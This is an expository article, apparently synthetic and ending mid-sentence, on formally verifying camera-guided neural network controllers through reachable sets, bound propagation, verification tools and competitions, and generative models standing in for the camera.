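# Set-based verification of camera-guided neural network controllers and its scaling to larger images

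## What does it mean to prove that a camera-guided controller is safe?

A camera-guided controller is a neural network that turns camera images into commands for a vehicle, such as a steering angle or a braking force. The usual way to check one is to drive the vehicle on a test track or in a simulator and count the failures, but this covers only the runs that someone thought to try. Set-based verification uses a mathematical model of the vehicle, the camera and the network to compute every state the vehicle could reach from a whole range of starting points, and then checks whether any of those states is a failure. If none is, the controller is safe in the model on all of the infinitely many possible runs from those starting points.

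The idea is older than its use with cameras. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan trace the formal study of computers that control physical processes to the early 1990s, and describe tools that now handle linear systems with more than a billion state variables and nonlinear ones with tens. A camera adds two difficulties: an image is hundreds or thousands of numbers that all pass through the network at once, and nobody has a formula that specifies which images can occur.

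### Once round the loop

Take an aircraft taxiing along a runway. At some instant it is 3 m to the left of the centreline with its nose 2° off straight. Those two numbers are its state. A camera on the wing takes a picture, which depends on the state and on much else besides: the sun, the clouds, the tyre marks on the tarmac. The network turns the picture into a steering angle. The steering angle, the speed and some elementary mechanics fix where the aircraft will be a moment later, and there the camera takes its next picture. This repeating cycle is the closed loop. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one turn of it as

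$$x_{k+1} = D(x_k,\; C(P(x_k, e_k))).$$

The formula reads from the inside out. At step $k$, the vehicle is in state $x_k$ and its environment is in condition $e_k$. The perception system $P$ (the camera) produces an image from both, the controller $C$ computes a command from the image, and the dynamics $D$ determine the next state from the current state and the command.

$C$ and $D$ can be inspected directly, since $C$ is a network with known weights and $D$ is often a line or two of mechanics. $P$ is harder to inspect. Some papers simplify it by leaving out the environment. For example, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) treats the camera as a function of the state alone, so each state has exactly one image and the model excludes variation such as weather.

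Proving that a camera-guided controller is safe requires analyzing the whole control loop, not just the neural network. The controller may recover from a large error on one image by the next, while small errors to the same side on every image can add up and steer the vehicle off the pavement.

### The aircraft and the car

Two systems serve as the main test cases in this literature. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, set up the aircraft problem. A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxis at a constant speed $v = 5$ m/s along a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Its state consists of the crosstrack position $p$, which is the distance in metres to one side of the centreline, and the heading error $\theta$, which is the angle between the nose and the centreline. They change according to

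$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi_k,$$

where $\Delta t = 0.05$ s is the time step, $L = 5$ m is the distance between the front and back wheels, and $\phi_k$ is the steering angle. The wing camera's colour picture shrinks to 8×16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers, before it reaches the network. From these the network produces estimates $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ of the state, and a fixed rule turns them into a steering angle:

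$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta.$$

If the network estimates the aircraft's position correctly, an aircraft 5 m off centre and pointing straight along the runway gets a steering angle of 3.7° back towards the middle. The controller computes a new angle once a second and holds it until the next one. The runway's edges lie at $p = \pm 10$ m. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft never crosses them and that it ends up near the centre.

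The other system is a car that has to stop behind a stationary vehicle. Its state is the distance $d$ to the obstacle and its own speed, which is now a variable $v_k$. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give the dynamics as

$$d_{k+1} = d_k - v_k\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k - (a_0 + a_1 u_k)\,\Delta t,$$

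with $a_0 = 2.53$ m/s², $a_1 = 5.40$ m/s² and a braking command $u_k$ between 0 and 1. The controller acts 20 times a second, so $\Delta t$ is again 0.05 s. A car doing 15 m/s at 40 m from the obstacle, with the brakes at half strength, is one step later at 39.25 m and about 14.74 m/s. The camera image has 32×32 pixels, which makes 1,024 numbers in grey and 3,072 in colour. One part of the network, the perception head, estimates the distance from the image, and a second part turns that estimate and the true speed into the braking command. The car fails if $d$ reaches zero before the speed does.

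The starting states cover distances from 0 to 60 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s. The car slows at 2.53 m/s² even when the network commands no braking, so it comes to rest from 30 m/s within 238 steps, or 11.9 s, which is exactly the period that Akinwande and colleagues examine. The car therefore always stops within that period, and the only open question is where. At full braking it slows at 7.93 m/s² and needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s, so a start at that speed with 50 m to go ends in a collision whatever the network does. By the same calculation, nearly a third of the starting states lead to a collision under any controller, so no sound method can prove them safe.

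Neither system involves a physical camera. The aircraft's images come from X-Plane and the car's from a driving simulator, CARLA.

### Reachable sets and sound methods

Let $I$ be the set of allowed starting states and $E$ the set of allowed environments. For the aircraft, $I$ might be any position on the runway with a heading error of at most 10°. The reachable set at step $k$ is

$$R_k = \{\,x_k \;:\; x_0 \in I,\ e_0, \dots, e_{k-1} \in E\,\},$$

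that is, every state in which some allowed start and some allowed sequence of environments can leave the vehicle after $k$ steps. The unsafe set $U$ contains the states that count as failures, such as $|p| > 10$ for the aircraft. The system is safe up to step $K$ exactly when none of the sets $R_0, \dots, R_K$ shares a state with $U$.

This definition is stricter than real conditions require. Each $e_i$ may be anything in $E$, regardless of the one before it, so $R_k$ includes runs in which the light changes from dawn to noon and back within a tenth of a second. A proof that covers these runs also covers runs with ordinary changes in light, but a failure that occurs only in an unrealistic run may not matter in practice.

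Computing $R_k$ exactly is typically intractable, as Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) note in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. Verifiers instead compute an overapproximation $\bar R_k \supseteq R_k$, a bigger set with a simpler shape, often a box, that is guaranteed to contain $R_k$. A method is sound if its computed sets include every state that the modelled system can reach.

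A sound method never verifies an unsafe system, but it can fail to verify a safe one. If the vehicle can reach an unsafe state, that state lies in $R_k$ and hence in $\bar R_k$, so comparing $\bar R_k$ with $U$ will detect it. But suppose every position the aircraft can reach is within 9.4 m of the centreline, while the box around those positions extends to 10.3 m, past the runway's edge. The method cannot distinguish this from a real excursion, so it cannot prove safety. Chen and Sankaranarayanan show the same limitation in an automatic insulin pump. For one setting of the pump, the computed set proves that a patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For another, the analysis cannot establish the bound, which by itself leaves open whether the patient is in danger.

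In practice, researchers cut the starting states into a grid of small boxes, or cells, and examine each cell separately. For the car, the usual grid has 100×100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. Akinwande and colleagues sort cells into three outcomes:

- A *verified* cell is one whose computed sets prove every state in it safe.
- A *falsified* cell is one in which a simulated run, from some starting state in the cell, ends in a failure.
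- An *unresolved* cell is one with neither a proof nor a failing run.

Akinwande and colleagues mark a falsified cell as entirely unsafe, even though it may contain many safe states, to avoid overstating the verified region. Katz and colleagues had used only two labels, safe and inconclusive, which grouped cells that certainly lead off the runway with cells that were inconclusive only because the box around them was loose. Using three labels (safe, falsified and unresolved) is more useful because it separates failures of the controller or the brakes from limitations of the verification method.

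Soundness is also relative to the model. If the model's $P$ produces images unlike the camera's, even a correct proof does not apply to the real vehicle. A soundness proof also usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Akinwande and colleagues compute their bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and state that they do not claim soundness against rounding errors inside the software library that computes the bounds.

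### Why simulation is not proof

Simulation takes little compute and finds most failures, so running more simulations can seem like a good alternative to set-based verification.

Random simulations can miss rare failures. If a fraction $q$ of all runs from a cell fail, then $n$ independent random runs miss every failure with probability $(1-q)^n$. For $q$ = 1 in 10,000 and $n$ = 5,000, that probability is about 61%. Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations in each cell of the braking grid and found failures in 3,463 cells. Akinwande and colleagues later searched the same grid and confirmed failures in 3,464. So at least one of the grid's 10,000 cells was unsafe even though all 5,000 of its original simulations had succeeded.

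Chen and Sankaranarayanan give a worse example, a system with three continuous variables in which only 6 of 5,000 random runs enter a particular one of its four modes of operation. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily. The closed loop adds to the difficulty because a run depends on the environment at every step as well as on the starting state. If the car hits the obstacle only after a long string of unfavourable images, random draws will seldom produce that string.

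Testing is still useful. The best argument for it here is *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020). The team tested an experimental Boeing network with the same job as the one above, in the same flight simulator, while varying the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. Boeing wanted the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline. In over 4,000 runs, it got there within ten seconds and stayed there only 55.2% of the time, and it left the runway in 9.1% of runs. One cause was the plane's own shadow, which entered the picture shortly after noon on clear days. When the team turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon performance went away. Retraining on more varied images cut runway departures to 0.6% of runs in the best version, though that version still failed at an intersection with another runway.

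That is a real improvement, and the tests led to it. But 0.6% is an estimate for one way of drawing random conditions. Even 0% would have been an estimate, because tests can prove that a system can fail, but no number of successful runs can rule out failure.

### Why small pixel changes are the wrong guarantee

Proofs about image networks do exist in large numbers, and most of them concern something else. The standard property is robustness to small perturbations, which Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, write for a classifier $f$ and a given image $x^*$ as

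$$d(x^*, x) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ implies } \ f(x^*) = f(x).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two images. The condition means that no image within $\varepsilon$ of this one gets a different label. Verifiers often define $d$ as the largest change in any single pixel.

This condition describes sensor noise fairly well but a moving camera very badly. Suppose the centreline is white (value 1), the tarmac is black (value 0), and the aircraft drifts until the line falls one pixel further to the left. The pixels the line has left change from 1 to 0, and those it now covers change from 0 to 1, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be 1 to include this harmless picture. The condition would then admit every 8×16 image, including blank ones and chequerboards, and no useful controller could satisfy it. Estornell and colleagues similarly point out that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel,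 and that a pixel-wise bound wide enough to allow for it would be vacuous. The shadow that caused errors in the Boeing network poses the same problem, since it darkens a whole patch at once.

The evidence suggests that robustness to pixel noise may not carry over to camera movement. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) derived bounds on how each pixel of a flat scene changes as the camera moves, and used them to check a network that decides whether a runway is visible. They could certify its answer on only 16% of test images when the camera shifted by up to 10 cm, and on 1% when it rotated by up to 1°. The network had not been trained for robustness, and failing to certify an image does not prove that the network gets it wrong. But they also examined standard benchmark networks for recognising digits and objects, some of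 them trained against pixel-level attacks, and found them less robust to several kinds of camera movement than to the usual pixel perturbations.

The robustness property also doesn't match what a steering controller needs to do, and better bounds would not fix this. The property requires the output to stay the same, but a steering controller's output should change by the right amount when the aircraft moves. Safety depends on where a few hundred consecutive outputs take the aircraft. Earlier work on the taxiing problem did search for sequences of pixel noise that would steer the aircraft off the runway. Katz and colleagues object that this search gave no guarantees and could represent only noise, not lighting or skid marks.

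### All images that look like a runway

A proof about the loop requires, for each state, the set of images that the camera might produce there. For the aircraft, Katz and colleagues note, this would mean defining in terms of pixels all images that look like a runway. No such definition exists, and an example from Xie and colleagues gives a good reason not to expect one. To express in pixels the rule that a car must slow down when a stop sign comes into view, one would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign. Anyone who could do that could program a detector directly, without machine learning. Cai and colleagues describe the same difficulty with "a car that is 5 meters ahead", because the image also depends on what the car looks like, the weather and whatever else is on the road.

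The way around this is to learn the set of images from examples. A generative model is a network trained on example images to produce new ones like them. Here it takes the vehicle's state as an input, so it produces images the camera might record from that state. A latent variable is an extra input to the model. Changing it within a fixed range changes the image while the state stays the same, so it can represent everything in $e_k$ that was not explicitly specified.

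For image classifiers, *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) had already made this move, using a generator with a restricted range of latent variables to define which changes of lighting, for instance, a classifier should withstand. In the closed loop, the generator $\hat P$ takes the camera's place:

$$x_{k+1} = D(x_k,\; C(\hat P(x_k, z_k))),$$

with latent variables $z_k$ where the environment used to be. This is the surrogate system. It contains no undefined term. The vague requirement about cars 5 m ahead becomes a precise one about all the images that a particular network can produce for a distance of 5 m, and a verifier can work with that. The cost is that the theorem now concerns the generator's images. Cai and colleagues concede that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

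## How is a whole set of inputs passed through a neural network?

A neural network is a chain of simple operations, so a verifier can bound its output by passing a set of inputs through one operation at a time. Most of these operations are linear layers or ReLUs. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant, $h = Wx + b$. The convolutions common in image networks are also linear layers. A ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) = \max(0, h)$.

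Linear layers cause little difficulty on their own, and neither do ReLUs whose input $h$ never changes sign over the whole input set. If $h$ is never negative, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if $h$ is never positive, the output is always zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as linear. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, where $h$ can have either sign. The ReLU then bends the set at $h = 0$, and the methods below differ mainly in how much precision they lose there.

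A network with one input and two neurons is enough to compare them:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

At most one of the two terms is above zero, so $y$ is just $|x|$ and its true range is $[0, 1]$.

### Boxes

Interval bound propagation needs the least computation of any method, about as much as running the network twice. It stores a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $u$ for each neuron. At a linear layer, it computes an output's lower bound from the lower bounds of inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of inputs with negative weights. It does the reverse for the output's upper bound. At a ReLU, it replaces any negative bound with zero.

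In the example, $x$ and $-x$ both lie in $[-1, 1]$, so both ReLUs output values in $[0, 1]$, and the computed range of their sum is $[0, 2]$. To reach 2, $x$ would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The box still includes 2 because it stores only a range for each neuron, not how the neurons vary together. In a deep network, this overestimation happens at every layer, and the bounds can soon become too wide to prove anything.

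### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of that information by writing every neuron as a formula in the same few variables:

$$x = c + t_1 g_1 + \dots + t_m g_m, \qquad -1 \le t_i \le 1.$$

The method stores the centre $c$ and the vectors $g_i$, called generators. In two dimensions, the set they define is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. The method passes the set through a linear layer exactly by multiplying the centre and each generator by $W$ and adding $b$ to the centre.

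A zonotope cannot follow the kink of an unstable ReLU, so the method encloses the ReLU's graph in a slanted strip. It then adds a new variable $t'$, also between −1 and 1, for the position within the strip:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h) = \lambda h + \mu + \mu t', \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-\ell}, \quad \mu = \frac{-u\ell}{2(u-\ell)}.$$

With $\ell = -1$ and $u = 1$, $\lambda$ is 1/2 and $\mu$ is 1/4. If $x = t$, the two ReLUs become $t/2 + 1/4 + t'/4$ and $-t/2 + 1/4 + t''/4$. Both formulas contain the same $t$, so the $t/2$ terms cancel when the last layer adds the formulas. This leaves $1/2 + t'/4 + t''/4$, which ranges over exactly $[0, 1]$. But the set gains a generator for every unstable neuron, so it grows as it moves through the network.

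### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron between two linear functions, which need not be parallel. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the rule for an unstable ReLU:

$$\alpha h \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(h) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-\ell}\,(h - \ell), \qquad \ell < 0 < u.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over $[\ell, u]$. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope $\alpha$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at $h = 0$, where the gap is $-u\ell/(u-\ell)$. This gap is 0.5 for the interval $[-1, 1]$ and 0.05 for $[-0.1, 0.1]$, so narrower input intervals give tighter bounds.

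A verifier can carry the lines through a network forward or backward. The forward method stores a lower and an upper line for every neuron in terms of the network's input, and computes each layer's lines from those of the layer before. The backward method, which is the core of a method called CROWN, starts at the output and substitutes one layer at a time until only the input remains. The substitution is exact at a linear layer. At a ReLU, an upper bound on the output uses the neuron's upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative.

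In the example, the backward pass begins with $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$. Both coefficients are positive, so $y \le (h_1 + 1)/2 + (h_2 + 1)/2$. Substituting $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = -x$ cancels $x$ and leaves $y \le 1$. The lower bound is $(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)x$. If the slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are equal, this bound is 0 and the range is again $[0, 1]$. If $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the bound is $x$, which can be as low as −1. Both choices are sound, but the second is much looser, so an extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound.

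Working backward through the network usually gives tighter bounds than working forward, because terms can cancel before the method picks a line. Suppose the output of one unstable neuron reaches the end of the network by two routes, once with weight +1 and once with weight −1. The backward method adds the two weights to get zero, so the neuron drops out. The forward method gives the neuron separate upper and lower lines before the routes meet, and subtracting one line from the other leaves a gap that does not exist in the network.

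In the backward pass, the ReLU rule needs the bounds $\ell$ and $u$ for every unstable neuron, and the tightest common way to get them is to run a separate backward pass from each neuron. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, but a layer that produces an image has a neuron for each pixel, so it can need many passes. For that reason, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* computes the inner bounds forward and uses the backward pass only at the end.

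Linear relaxation works for any operation, not just ReLUs, if we can find linear functions that bound it above and below. Li and colleagues give such bounds for sines and products of two variables, among others. Equations of motion contain many of these terms.

### Star sets

A star set has the same formula as a zonotope, but with constraints on the variables. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it as

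$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} t_i g_i \;:\; P t \le q \,\Big\},$$

where the matrix $P$ and vector $q$ hold any number of linear inequalities on the $t_i$. If the inequalities say only that each $t_i$ lies between −1 and 1, the star is a zonotope. A linear layer again changes only the centre and the generators, and leaves $P$ and $q$ as they were.

The exact method handles an unstable ReLU by splitting the star in two, adding the inequality $h \ge 0$ to one copy and $h \le 0$ to the other. The neuron is stable in each copy, so the split adds no approximation error. In the example, this produces one star in which $x \ge 0$ and $y = x$ and another in which $x \le 0$ and $y = -x$, which together describe $|x|$ exactly.

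The approximate method keeps a single star. It introduces a variable $z$ for the ReLU's output and adds three inequalities: $z \ge 0$, $z \ge h$, and the upper line from the previous section. These enclose the ReLU's graph in a triangle that is smaller than the zonotope's strip and bounded below by both extreme lower lines.

This makes no difference to the range of $y$, since zonotopes and linear relaxation already give $[0, 1]$. It does affect the relation between $y$ and $x$, which matters in a closed loop because the next state depends on both the current state and the command. For example, the true range of $y - x$ is $[0, 2]$. Boxes give $[-1, 3]$ and the zonotope gives $[-1, 2]$. The approximate star gives $[0, 2]$, because its inequalities include $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge x$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \ge 0$. Linear relaxation also gives $[0, 2]$, but only with the slopes 1 and 0, which were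 the bad choice for $y$ itself, so its slopes have to be chosen separately for $y$ and $y - x$, while the same star gives the exact range of both.

However, finding a range from a star requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, and a verifier needs such ranges to tell which neurons are unstable. *NNV* (2020), which describes an earlier version of the NNV tool, reduces the number of these programs by first estimating the ranges quickly from those of the $t_i$ alone.

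### Exact and approximate analysis

In principle, exact analysis of a ReLU network can always settle a question, while approximate analysis may not. But each cut can double the number of stars, so $n$ unstable neurons can produce up to $2^n$ stars, which is more than a billion for $n = 30$. Many sign combinations are impossible in practice and drop out, but Tumlin and colleagues still describe exact analysis as potentially intractable for large networks because of this growth.

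A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem altogether. Neural network verification is NP-complete (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*), so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a test set that illustrates this. Its creator turned random logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables into small ReLU networks, each of which can produce a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such puzzle has a solution.

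Another test set in the same competition supports the view that unstable neurons make a network hard to verify. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons, and the same property then becomes harder to verify. Difficulty therefore depends partly on how a network is built, so a designer can reduce it.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines approximate bounds that are quick to compute with as much splitting as the problem needs. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole input set and stops if the bounds prove the property. Otherwise, it splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each part, setting aside the parts it proves.

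Suppose we want to prove that $y \le 1.2$ in the two-neuron example, using only boxes. On $[-1, 1]$ the upper bound is 2, which is inconclusive. Cutting the interval at $x = 0$ makes both neurons stable on each half. The second ReLU is zero on $[0, 1]$ and the first is zero on $[-1, 0]$, so boxes give the exact range $[0, 1]$ on each half, which proves the bound. The choice of cut matters a good deal. Cutting at $x = 0.5$ would have helped less, because boxes still give $[0, 1.5]$ on the left-hand part, which is too loose to prove the bound.

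This method, called input splitting, works well when a network has few inputs, because halving every side of a box makes 16 pieces with four inputs but 1,024 with ten. The number of neurons matters less. One VNN-COMP test set joins the aircraft taxiing controller from Katz and colleagues to its image generator. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, two for the state and two latent variables.

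Networks that take whole images have too many inputs to split, so verifiers split on neurons instead. They pick an unstable neuron and consider the cases $h \ge 0$ and $h \le 0$ separately. For a neuron deep in the network, the inputs with $h \ge 0$ do not form a box, so linear relaxation needs some way to use the extra condition. β-CROWN subtracts $\beta h$, with $\beta \ge 0$, from the lower line. Where $h \ge 0$, this can only lower the line, so the bound stays sound, and a good choice of $\beta$ raises the minimum over the whole box. Suppose the lower line is $x$, the box is $[-1, 1]$ and the condition is $x \ge 0$. The minimum of $x$ over the box is −1, but with $\beta = 1$ the line becomes $x - x = 0$ and the bound rises to 0, the exact minimum for that half.

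Neuron splitting in branch and bound resembles exact star analysis, but it splits only where the bounds are inconclusive, rather than at every unstable neuron. Branch and bound mainly determines whether a given property holds, while the additional splits in exact star analysis produce the full set of outputs.

In practice, verifiers also look for counterexamples before attempting a proof. Li and colleagues describe the usual order in α,β-CROWN. The verifier first runs a gradient-based search for an input that violates the property. If it finds none, it computes one round of bounds without splitting. If that doesn't prove the property, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller pieces and continues to look for violations in them. A run that exceeds its time limit is inconclusive.

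### The tools and how well they work

Four tools recur in work on camera-guided controllers:

- **α,β-CROWN** uses linear relaxation with optimised slopes (the α) and neuron-splitting conditions (the β) inside branch and bound. It runs on graphics processors, where it can bound tens of thousands of pieces at the same time.
- **nnenum** uses star sets for ReLU networks. It tries coarser approximations along the way but can fall back on exact analysis.
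- **NNV** also uses star sets and offers both exact and approximate methods. For the 2026 competition its team set it to search for counterexamples first, then try looser star approximations, then tighter ones, and to run the exact method last.
- **StarV**, which Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, present, reimplements the star methods in Python. It adds a sparse format that saves memory on image networks, and a version of the star set that carries a probability distribution, so that the tool can compute how likely a failure is.

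NNV also has a statistical mode for networks too large for its other methods. It draws samples, which scales well, but its guarantee holds only with a certain probability and is not a proof.

VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, compares these approaches. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and the 2026 results cover 13 tools, which do not include StarV. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions, and the table gives the results for some of the entrants.

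| Tool | Main approach | Properties proved | Violations found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear relaxation, branch and bound | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck | mixture, with branch and bound | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NNV | star sets | 1,028 | 963 | none listed |
| nnenum | star sets | 683 | 695 | 58 |
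| SuperSimple | linear relaxation, no splitting | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN settled about 94% of the questions. The comparison with SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, gives some idea of what splitting contributes. SuperSimple uses the same kind of linear bounds without branch and bound, and it found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Not all of the gap is due to splitting, since SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor. nnenum's low numbers partly reflect that it entered only about half of the test sets.

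The runner-up, vibecheck, is a newcomer that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Both also work on nnenum. Vibecheck combines zonotopes, star sets and optimised linear relaxation with its own branch-and-bound solver.

The last column is a reminder that a sound method can still have an unsound implementation. The competition's figures do not separate false proofs from missing or invalid counterexamples, so they cannot show how often a tool wrongly declared something safe. Still, a "verified" result depends on the tool's code being correct, and the organisers name proofs that another program could check as a longer-term goal.

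The ranking is also a weak guide to performance on image generators, because only a few of the 24 test sets in the main track contain one. Many of the others concern small pixel changes or networks that don't involve images. The questions also have to fit within the competition's time limits, so a 94% success rate doesn't mean that exact verification is nearly solved. On six image classifiers trained to be robust and easy to verify, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions even with 1,000 seconds for each.

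### From one network to a closed loop

Everything above covers a single pass through a network, but verifying a closed loop requires alternating between the network and the equations of motion. The basic procedure is easiest to see for a controller that receives the state directly, without a camera.

Katz and colleagues describe the method that later work built on. For each cell of the grid, they use a network verifier to find the smallest and largest commands the controller can issue anywhere in that cell. They then apply the dynamics to the cell and its range of commands to get a box of possible next states. Every cell that overlaps this box counts as a possible successor.

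Suppose the controller of the braking car from the previous section receives the true distance and speed. One cell covers distances from 39.6 to 40.2 m and speeds from 15.0 to 15.3 m/s, and the verifier proves that the braking command in this cell always lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The shortest next distance combines the shortest current distance with the highest speed, which gives 39.6 − 0.05 × 15.3, or about 38.84 m. The longest is 40.2 − 0.05 × 15.0 = 39.45 m. The next speed is lowest, at about 14.71 m/s, when the car starts at 15.0 m/s with a braking command of 0.6. It is highest, at about 15.07 m/s, when the car starts at 15.3 m/s with a command of 0.4.

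Cai and colleagues call this step monotonic analysis, because it requires each next value to either always rise or always fall as a given input increases. The resulting box is only slightly larger than the original cell, but it crosses grid lines in both directions and so overlaps four cells. The next step starts from all four, which together cover four times the original area. The calculation also pairs the slowest car with the hardest braking without checking whether the controller ever brakes that hard at that speed. Both losses of precision recur at every step.

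Once each cell has a list of successors, the rest is bookkeeping. Let $F(c)$ be 1 if the analysis cannot exclude a failure from cell $c$, and 0 if it can. Unsafe cells have $F(c) = 1$, and for the others

$$F(c) = \max_{c' \in \mathrm{next}(c)} F(c'),$$

where $\mathrm{next}(c)$ is the set of possible successors. In other words, the verifier marks the unsafe cells, then every cell with a marked successor, and repeats until no new marks appear. Any cell still unmarked is safe for an unlimited number of steps. The same lists can be followed forward from the starting cells to find where the vehicle may end up, which is how Katz and colleagues check that the aircraft approaches the centreline.

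With a grid, the verifier analyses each cell's commands only once, however many runs pass through that cell. *Action-Guided Reachability* instead drops the grid after the first step and carries the box itself forward, computing new command bounds at each step. This avoids rounding outward to whole cells, but every starting cell then needs its own sequence of network analyses.

More refined tools for state-based loops track how the command depends on the state. Sasaki and colleagues report on four that took part in the 2026 ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for closed-loop verification with 12 test systems. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines the linear bounds from CROWN with Taylor models, which describe the vehicle's motion by a polynomial plus an error interval. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose sides can be curved. The controllers in these tests are small compared with image networks.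 The one for adaptive cruise control has five layers of 20 neurons and takes five numbers as input.

Katz and colleagues could not apply the grid method directly to a controller that reads images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Even for the aircraft's small images, splitting each pixel's range in two would make $2^{128}$ cells, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

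## How can a generative model stand in for the camera?

Katz and colleagues avoided the $2^{128}$ cells by not treating the pixels as inputs. They trained a generator that turns a state and two latent variables into an image, connected its output to the controller's input, and verified the combined network, which has only four inputs. They presented the method at a conference in 2021 and in a journal article in 2022, and others, including Cai and colleagues, have built on it.

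*Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (Katz, 2023) points out that a controller that reads the state directly has few inputs and a clear definition of which inputs can occur. A controller that reads images lacks both, but adding a generator restores them.

### Joining the generator to the controller

If $\hat P$ is the generator and $C$ the controller, the joined network is

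$$N(p, \theta, z_1, z_2) = C(\hat P(p, \theta, z_1, z_2)).$$

The combined network takes four inputs, which are the aircraft's crosstrack position, its heading error and the two latent variables, and it outputs the steering angle. The 128 pixel values are intermediate values, like those in any hidden layer, so a verifier only has to split the four inputs.

Joining the networks also restricts the analysis to images that the generator can produce. For example, a proof about $N$ has to cover a chequerboard only if the generator produces one for some state and latent values. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes the same construction and adds that it is convenient because many safety requirements concern the vehicle's state. A requirement such as "stay within 10 m of the centreline" would be hard to express in pixels.

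The latent variables are needed because position and heading do not fully determine the image. For example, the state does not include how far the aircraft has travelled along the runway, so the same state can produce images with the gaps between the centreline's dashes in different places. The location of these gaps can affect whether the controller fails. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) designed the taxiing controller and searched for small pixel disturbances that would steer the aircraft off the taxiway. When they replayed one sequence of these disturbances from different points along the taxiway, it succeeded only on runs where the aircraft crossed the centreline between two dashes.

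Nobody assigns the dashes to $z_1$ or $z_2$, though. Training determines what each latent variable changes, and one variable may mix several effects.

### Training a conditional GAN

The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a method introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014). In a GAN, the generator network turns random numbers into images, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than from the generator. If both networks could represent any function, the training problem would have a unique solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image.

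An ordinary GAN trained on runway pictures would produce more of them, but with no control over where the aircraft is. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (Mirza and Osindero, 2014) added control over the output by giving both the generator and the discriminator an extra input, which in the first experiment was the label of a handwritten digit. For the aircraft, the extra input is its state. The discriminator needs the state too, because otherwise it would accept a realistic picture from 5 m left of the centreline for an aircraft that is on the centreline.

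Let $Q(o, x)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $o$ is a real camera image, given the state $x$. The objective that Mirza and Osindero use then splits into two losses, one for each network:

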